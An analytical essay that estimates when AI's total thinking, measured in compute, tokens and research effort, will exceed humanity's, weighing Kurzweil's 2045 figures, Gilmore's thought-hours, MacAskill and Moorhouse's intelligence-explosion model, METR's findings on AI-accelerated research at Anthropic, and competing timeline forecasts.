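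The best-known date in this area is 2045, from Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). People sometimes take it as the year when machines overtake human thinking, but on Kurzweil's own figures that happens more than a decade earlier. He expected the machines built in a single year to roughly equal the capacity of all living people by the early 2030s. He didn't think that would be enough to transform human life, so he set the date he called the Singularity later, using this arithmetic:

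- People: 10^16 calculations per second per brain × 10^10 people = 10^26 per second.
- Machines: by the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, and the world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing. That buys 10^35 per second.

Kurzweil predicted that the machines built in 2045 alone would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. He projected the price of computing by extending a century of data on calculations per dollar, which he expected to keep rising at an increasing rate. He kept the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

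The spending has arrived early. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. But the price is nowhere near on course. At 2.5 times a year, the world's stock grows by about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. For a trillion dollars to buy 10^35 in 2045, it would have to buy about 4.5 times as much each year as the year before, for 19 years in a row. At the 1.5-fold annual improvement of recent AI chips, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy about 7 × 10^25 FLOP/s. That is a little less than one humanity by Kurzweil's count, where he expected a billion. (This treats his "calculations" as FLOP.)

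His crossing date holds up much better than his Singularity date. The formula gives 2035 using his figures of 10^16 per brain and 10^10 people, with today's stock of AI compute growing 2.5-fold a year.

Kurzweil also expected AI to help improve AI. If it does, g would rise over time and the formula would give dates that are too late. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme version, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the total grows. Mathematically, the total becomes infinite on a definite date. They point out that frictions slow growth in any real system long before that, and nobody knows at what point this would happen to AI research. The electricity needed to match eight billion brains suggests that frictions could slow hardware growth fairly early.

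### When better algorithms bring the date forward

Whether to include gains in algorithmic efficiency depends on the denominator in the calculation. The number of copies of a model that can run is the speed of the hardware divided by the computation each copy uses. If a new model has the same ability but uses a third of the computation, the same chips can run three times as many copies. Growth in hardware and growth in efficiency therefore multiply, so if hardware grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency grows 3 times, the number of copies grows 7.5 times a year.

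To count brain-equivalents, one divides the speed of the hardware by 10^15 FLOP/s, and a better algorithm changes neither number.

Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers in October 2025, which they noted is small compared with the world's working population. If that population is about 3.5 billion, it is about 500 times larger.

- Hardware alone, at 2.5 times a year: ln(500) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 6.8 years, or mid-2032.
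- Hardware and algorithms, at 7.5 times a year: ln(500) ÷ ln(7.5) ≈ 3.1 years, or late 2028.

Genewein and colleagues make a similar projection, with effective compute growing tenfold each year. After ten years it would be 10^10 times larger, enough to run more copies of a model than there are people for every copy that can run today. Starting from a single copy, the formula gives ln(8 × 10^9) ÷ ln(10) = 9.9 years to reach one copy per person.

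Projections like these hold the ability of each copy fixed, so the 3.5 billion workers of 2028 would be only as capable as GPT-5. But developers use much of their efficiency gains to run more capable models. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that such models may need much more computation, and that much of the new hardware may go to research or to generating training data instead of serving users. The number of copies of the best model could therefore grow by much less than a factor of 7.5 a year, even if every trend in the calculation continues.

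Falling prices can also overstate gains in algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that efficiency at inference improves about threefold a year for open models, but they cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. Those prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between providers. Multiplying the price trend by growth in hardware would count the improvement in chips twice.

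### Gilmore's thought-hours

In a 2024 estimate on his website, David Gilmore tried to count thinking more directly. He used a unit called the thought-hour, equal to 10,000 tokens, to represent what one person thinks in an hour.

- People: a billion knowledge workers produce 1.9 trillion thought-hours a year, which works out to 1,900 hours each.
- AI: 500,000 H100s produce 85 billion thought-hours a year.

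Human thinking therefore exceeded AI thinking by a factor of 22. Gilmore projected that AI would catch up in about 10 years, or in 4 with better algorithms. By the crossing formula, these projections imply growth by factors of about 1.4 and 2.2 a year, respectively. Both rates are lower than the recent growth rate of hardware alone.

But the AI figure is 60 times too low. Gilmore started from a speed of 3,269 tokens per second and multiplied by 60 to get tokens per hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds. The corrected figures here are a recalculation from his inputs, and he is not the source of them:

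- 3,269 tokens per second × 3,600 ≈ 11.8 million tokens an hour, or 1,177 thought-hours
- 1,177 × 8,760 hours a year × 500,000 chips ≈ 5.2 trillion thought-hours a year

Gilmore's own assumptions imply that AI was already doing 2.7 times as much thinking as the world's knowledge workers in 2024.

The corrected result may still be wrong, because it requires each of the 500,000 chips to write 3,269 tokens per second around the clock. His original 85 billion requires the same, apart from the slip. H100s usually come in servers of eight, and if 3,269 tokens per second were the speed of a whole server, the AI total would drop to about 640 billion thought-hours, a third of the human figure.

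A single H100 can reach 3,269 tokens per second, but only with a fairly small model. By the 2N formula, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 5% of the chip's rated speed. One with 70 billion, the size of Chinchilla, would need 46%, well above the 5 to 30% that Denain and colleagues assume for inference. Epoch AI's estimates for the much newer Kimi K2.6 work out to about 2,350 written tokens per second for each H100-equivalent on short requests, and only about 60 on very long ones. So 3,269 is believable for short answers from a small model, but far too high for an agent that reads long files as it works.

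The comparison is just as sensitive to the assumed speed of human thought. A rate of 10,000 tokens an hour equals 125 words a minute, but Denain and colleagues put the speed of thought at 380 words a minute, which makes a thought-hour about 30,000 tokens. The corrected AI total then falls to 1.7 trillion thought-hours, and people are slightly ahead again.

Actual token volumes give a better test, because using them doesn't require assuming that all the chips are busy writing. In spring 2026 all providers together processed about 440 trillion tokens a day. If models read 8 tokens for each one they write, they write 49 trillion a day, or 1.8 trillion of Gilmore's thought-hours a year, which almost exactly matches the total for his billion knowledge workers. If they read 25 tokens for each one they write, the figure is about 0.6 trillion, and at 128 it is 0.1 trillion. Gilmore expected AI thinking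 to exceed human thinking in 4 to 10 years. Two years after his estimate, it may just about have done so, if one accepts his unit and the 8-to-1 ratio, which is the most favourable guess.

### The crossing in tokens

If AI thinking comes to exceed human thinking in volume, it should do so years earlier measured in tokens than in computation, because the brain uses 200 to 1,200 times as much computation per token as GPT-5. If hardware capacity grows 2.5-fold each year, the gap between the two dates is about 6 to 8 years (ln(200) ÷ ln(2.5) to ln(1,200) ÷ ln(2.5)).

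A commenter on the forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* starts from a similar gap and concludes that language models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. The dates for hardware suit readers who find that convincing, while the dates below suit those who care only about how much text the models produce.

If all tokens count, AI already exceeds humans, processing about 330 trillion words a day compared with the 100 trillion that people produce. Running the formula backwards, assuming growth of 4.5 to 10 times a year, puts the crossing in the second half of 2025. AI is still ahead if human listening counts as well as speaking, but it might not be if AI's rereading of cached text is excluded. If cached text made up 85% of every provider's tokens, as it did for agents on OpenRouter, AI would process fewer than 50 trillion new words a day and would still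 be behind humans.

If only output is counted, AI thinking probably hasn't exceeded human thinking yet, and how soon it does depends on the growth rate. Google's figures suggest that the tenfold annual growth Epoch AI describes has since slowed. According to I/O Fund, an investment research site, Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. That was 330 times as many as two years earlier and 7 times as many as one year earlier, so growth slowed from about 47-fold in the first year to 7-fold in the second. Use of Google's Gemini models grew 120% in the six months to the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly fivefold.

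The table shows how many years from spring 2026 it would take until AI writes as many words a day as people produce, and until it writes as many as they think (2,900 trillion).

| Tokens read per token written | AI's written words a day | Years to match words produced, growing 10 times a year | Growing 4.5 times | Years to match words thought, growing 10 times a year | Growing 4.5 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
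| 8 | 37 trillion | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 13 trillion | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 128 | 2.5 trillion | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

So AI's written output would overtake human speech and writing sometime between autumn 2026 and late 2028, and would overtake the words that go through people's heads sometime between 2028 and early 2031.

The columns for slower growth are more believable, because chips limit how much text the models can produce. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run a fixed model on requests of a fixed length grows by a factor of 3.4 each year. It expects demand to grow faster, raising the price of the best models and moving ordinary users to smaller ones. Text output can grow faster than 3.4 times a year for a while if some chips are idle or users accept smaller models.

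People produce the equivalent of about 1.5 billion tokens per second. By Epoch's estimates, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 13 times as many if every request were short, but only a third as many if every request were a long coding session. The same hardware will therefore generate fewer tokens as agents do more of the work.

In some workplaces, AI already writes more than the staff could think in words. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If the AI read 25 tokens for each one it wrote, it wrote around 1 million tokens per employee per day. A person thinking in words for eight hours produces about 240,000. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys 5 million written tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million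 software engineers who use AI every day each had it write 25 million tokens a day, the total would be 350 trillion a day, more than twice what everyone on Earth says and writes. At Meta's rate, the total would be about a tenth of what people say and write.

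## When would AI thinking exceed human thinking in useful work?

Forecasts for when AI will be able to do a researcher's or a remote worker's whole job run from 2027 to about 2045. If the number of AI copies keeps growing at recent rates, it could pass the number of people alive within a few years of AI reaching that ability. How much work they would do is harder to estimate, because ten times as many copies won't do ten times as much.

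### From 100,000 AI researchers to eight billion

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out an explicit model of this crossing in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They count AI research effort, meaning how many human researchers it would take to contribute as much to research as all running AI systems do. Two trends determine how fast it grows:

- Running a model of a given ability gets about 10 times cheaper each year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By the time MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper in 2025, a model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04, which is 500 times less.
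- The hardware available for inference grows about 2.5 times a year. This rests mainly on the combined speed of Nvidia's chips, which had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019.

Multiplying the two gives 25-fold growth a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore say that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster, which is 2,400% divided by 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of only about 80, since AI research effort would double every two and a half months and the number of human researchers every 18 years.

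They then imagine a starting population of 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts. It grows past the world's 10 million or so human researchers, and then past all 8 billion people. The crossing formula gives the time each step would take:

| Growth per year | Years to pass 10 million researchers | Years to pass 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 times | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 7.5 times | 2.3 | 5.6 |
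| 5 times | 2.9 | 7.0 |

The bottom row is their conservative case for the decade after AI catches up with human researchers. It assumes that power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing, that algorithms improve 2.5 times a year, and that inference hardware doubles every year. On those assumptions, AI research effort would still grow about ten-million-fold in ten years.

The middle row corrects the tenfold yearly fall in running costs, which looks like the weakest number in the model and partly counts cheaper chips twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold figure with a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability. But one of their footnotes gives a rule that implies smaller savings. If developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, training compute rises with the square of the model's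 size, while the running cost rises only in proportion to size. Halving the running cost then takes four times the effective training compute, so a tenfold gain in effective training compute makes models only √10, or about 3.2, times cheaper to run. This is close to the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues use for open models, and 3 × 2.5 = 7.5.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive case, growth stays at 25 times a year for a decade because AI systems improve their own software. This requires each doubling of research effort to at least double how well the software performs. Otherwise the process dies out. For example, the Xerox 914 photocopier, released in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library, including those designing the next photocopier, but this didn't make photocopiers improve explosively. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining loop in AI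 at roughly even.

These growth rates don't give a start date. The formula requires a starting number of AI researchers, and that number has no clear meaning while AI systems can't do the whole job. If a model can't judge which experiments are worth running, people still have to make that decision, even with a million copies of the model.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one. They base this on how quickly abilities have improved. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts. They also expect at least one more leap in effective compute as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 before scaling runs into limits. That expectation seems reasonable, but trends in cost and hardware don't show whether such a leap would be enough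 to produce an AI that can do a researcher's work, so any answer is a guess.

### Would the extra copies do more work?

Genewein and colleagues project ten-billion-fold growth in a decade, but they acknowledge that better models might use up much of the added compute. They expect this especially where people compete. In computer security, for example, cheaper AI helps both attackers and defenders, so both have a reason to pay for the best model available.

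This would delay the crossing, though probably not by decades. If a model as good as a human researcher cost 1,000 times as much to run as today's models, growth of 7.5 times a year would make up the difference in 3.4 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that counting copies is too cautious. Developers will run fewer, smarter models only where that gets more done, so having the option can only increase the total work. They cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves that four world-class players suggested. The game is a good example of ability beating numbers, but it is also a reason to doubt that a billion copies of a mediocre researcher would be worth much. The argument therefore makes the date when AI thinking exceeds human thinking depend even more on how able each copy is.

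Some work would become very cheap even if AI stopped getting smarter. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that if spending on hardware stopped growing, the compute cost of a fixed task would still fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a task that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization" and note that any work that still required people would then slow down everything else.

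**Duplicated effort.** When more people work on a problem at the same time, more of them do the same thing. Economists model this by raising research effort to a power below one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75:

speed of research ∝ (research effort)^0.75

A hundred times the effort then gives 100^0.75, or about 30, times the speed. Going from 10 million researchers to the equivalent of 8 billion multiplies the effort by 800 and the speed by about 150.

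The penalty may be smaller for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among people comes from a fall in average ability as the profession grows, because the most able people tend to go into research first. Copies of a model don't get worse as their number grows.

Discoveries also get harder as people use up the easy ones. The effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, roughly doubling every year. Their conservative case far exceeds that, giving more than 300 years of progress.

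This takes a rule based on a 20-fold increase in researchers and applies it to a ten-million-fold increase. Another of their footnotes, which credits the idea to Phil Trammell, shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose that extra researchers take on the easily divided work first, until almost all that remains is work that has to happen in sequence. The speed of research might then rise only with the logarithm of effort. If this rule and the power rule agree for small increases from today's level, a ten-million-fold increase in effort gives:

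- under the power rule, about 180,000 times the speed
- under the logarithmic rule, about 13 times the speed

Neither figure accounts for discoveries getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that under the logarithmic rule, a century of progress in a decade is no longer clearly achievable. Research effort has never been seen to grow by nearly this much, so there is little evidence for choosing between the rules.

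**Experiments and physical work.** A drug trial takes months or years, no matter how many researchers are waiting for the result. Laboratories and test plants also take time and money to build, so extra thinking becomes less useful if their capacity doesn't grow too.

One reply is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly while medicine barely advanced. That may be true, but it changes what "a century of progress" means, since few people would accept a century of progress in mathematics in place of a century of progress in medicine.

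MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect abundant AI thinking to make each experiment much more informative. If experiments were the scarce resource, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best ones. People could switch from thinking to running experiments, and robots could later take over that work. This is a stronger reply, though nobody knows how far planning can replace trial and error.

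Converting AI results into an equivalent number of researchers can also be very misleading. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that matching one year of its output with laboratory methods would have taken 300 billion hours of research. At 2,000 hours a year, that is the work of 150 million researchers, or 15 times as many as exist. Biology clearly hasn't sped up by that much. Nobody would have spent 300 billion hours on those proteins, and AlphaFold doesn't provide everything an experiment would, such as details of how smaller molecules attach. Defining AI research effort by its contribution to research as a whole avoids this problem, but that contribution is much harder to measure than hours saved.

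### How much research does AI do now?

The best evidence comes from AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and reported its findings in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause.

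MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity as the point at which AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. With their exponent of 0.75, doubling the researchers makes research 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration, it has made Anthropic's progress 1.8 times as fast. By this definition, AI may already contribute as much to Anthropic's research as the company's human researchers do.

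The calculation is rough. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would put AI's contribution at between a third and 2.6 times the human contribution. Also, an exponent for research across the whole economy may not apply to a single company.

It also shows a problem with the definition. A tool that doubles every researcher's output adds as much as a second research staff, but it adds nothing without the first. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, as reported in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude does at least large chunks of the work in more than 90% of the research, including that 26%, but it isn't fully autonomous in any part Anthropic measured. Parity of this kind doesn't start the path from 100,000 researchers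 to 8 billion, because the copies still need people to direct them.

The work that people still have to do limits how much copies of an AI can help. If people must do a fraction p of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole job gets done 1/p times as fast.

- If AI took over 26% of the work completely, the rest would take 74% of the time, and research would go at most 1.35 times as fast.
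- At 90%, the limit is 10 times, whether there are a thousand copies or a billion.

Some Anthropic staff give much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. For research as a whole to go 12 times as fast, AI would have to remove nearly 92% of the work. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort, and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

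METR's main estimate is better supported, but outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

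Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish broadly agreed with METR. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

Evidence from other companies is less impressive. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The tasks that AI can complete in real research are much shorter than the forecasts imply. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had projected. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer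 can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

METR and Naam could both be right, because Anthropic may be improving its models twice as fast on tasks with clear answers while their usefulness on messy work grows more slowly. Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it doesn't directly test METR's estimate. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI. Attempts to measure this gap include simulated vending-machine businesses, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

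### When could AI do the whole job?

The earliest date forecast here comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human team in the world and no AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

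They published five days after METR's report and changed their forecast because of it. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the conclusion. METR's result surprised other people too. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Still, it takes a lot of extrapolation to get from assistants that double the pace of research to a laboratory that needs no people. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

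Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast, expects a broader change almost as soon. In an October 2026 interview quoted by Hot Air, he said that systems which match people in every kind of thinking, think much faster and "vastly outnumber humanity" are a couple of years away. In the same interview, he said he expected digital minds to outnumber people by the end of the decade and robots to do so in five to ten years. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes a similar prediction from his latest essay, that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

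The estimates fit AI thinking exceeding human thinking around the end of the decade better than within a couple of years. Memory shipped through 2027 could run an estimated 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models. If that number grew 7.5 times a year, it would pass 8 billion, roughly the number of people, in another two to three years, around 2030. It would take longer if matching people requires larger models. Patel mentions an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months but wouldn't say why, so the prediction is weak evidence about AI's ability.

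Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In 2025 they told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that they expected a much longer wait. Erdil expected AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier.

They start from how much compute earlier advances took. Over the previous decade or so, training compute grew by nine or ten factors of ten, and AI gained about three major abilities: playing complex games, using language fluently, and reasoning abstractly about code and mathematics. That is roughly one ability for every thousandfold increase. Besiroglu suggested that AI might still lack several more, such as staying coherent over long projects, acting independently, and understanding sight and sound as people do. If those are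 three separate abilities, they would need another billionfold increase. But he thought compute could grow by only three or four more factors of ten, enough for one more ability, before data centres and power plants took up a sizeable share of the world's output.

The list is a matter of judgement, and dividing up abilities differently would give a different date. Some of the abilities missing in 2025 have begun to appear, since Claude can now carry out most of some research tasks from a short instruction. METR's finding is a bigger challenge to the argument, because if AI speeds up research without faster growth in compute, counting factors of ten in compute will give dates that are too late. Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive economic growth eventually, but they don't find a runaway loop of AI improving AI plausible. They compare talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial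 Revolution a horsepower explosion, which leaves out the changes in farming, transport, law and finance that happened alongside it. FutureSearch lists both last in its tracker of forecasts for when AI will fully automate most cognitive labour.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put people out of work. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. He thinks adapting to AI will also take decades, though he allows that AI improving itself could break the pattern.

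This is a good reason to expect AI's useful work across the economy to lag behind its ability. It applies less to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers to reorganise.

The date when AI can do the whole job matters more than the growth rate after it, because hardware keeps accumulating until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse's starting population of 100,000 suits a model that arrives early and costs a lot to run. If frontier agents were as good as human researchers, the memory shipped through 2027 could run enough of them to outnumber the world's 10 million human researchers. If AI doesn't reach that level until 2045, there may be enough hardware by then to run billions of copies, so AI could outnumber the whole human population almost immediately.

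### Conscious digital minds

Some people who talk about AI minds outnumbering human ones mean conscious minds. That is a separate question from how much useful work AI does, because a translation is equally useful whether or not the system that produced it felt anything.

Patel said it isn't obvious to him that current AI systems lack sentience, because they have counterparts to some of the mental structures that people associate with consciousness, including emotions. The interviewer objected that everything known to be sentient is biological. Patel replied that everything known to be intelligent was also biological until recently. His reply answers the objection but gives no reason to think that AI is conscious, and he saw a good chance that even an exact digital copy of him wouldn't be conscious.

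If consciousness requires biology, there will be no conscious AI minds, however many chips companies build. Otherwise, counting them still requires deciding what one mind is, since a single set of parameters can be used for hundreds of conversations at once.
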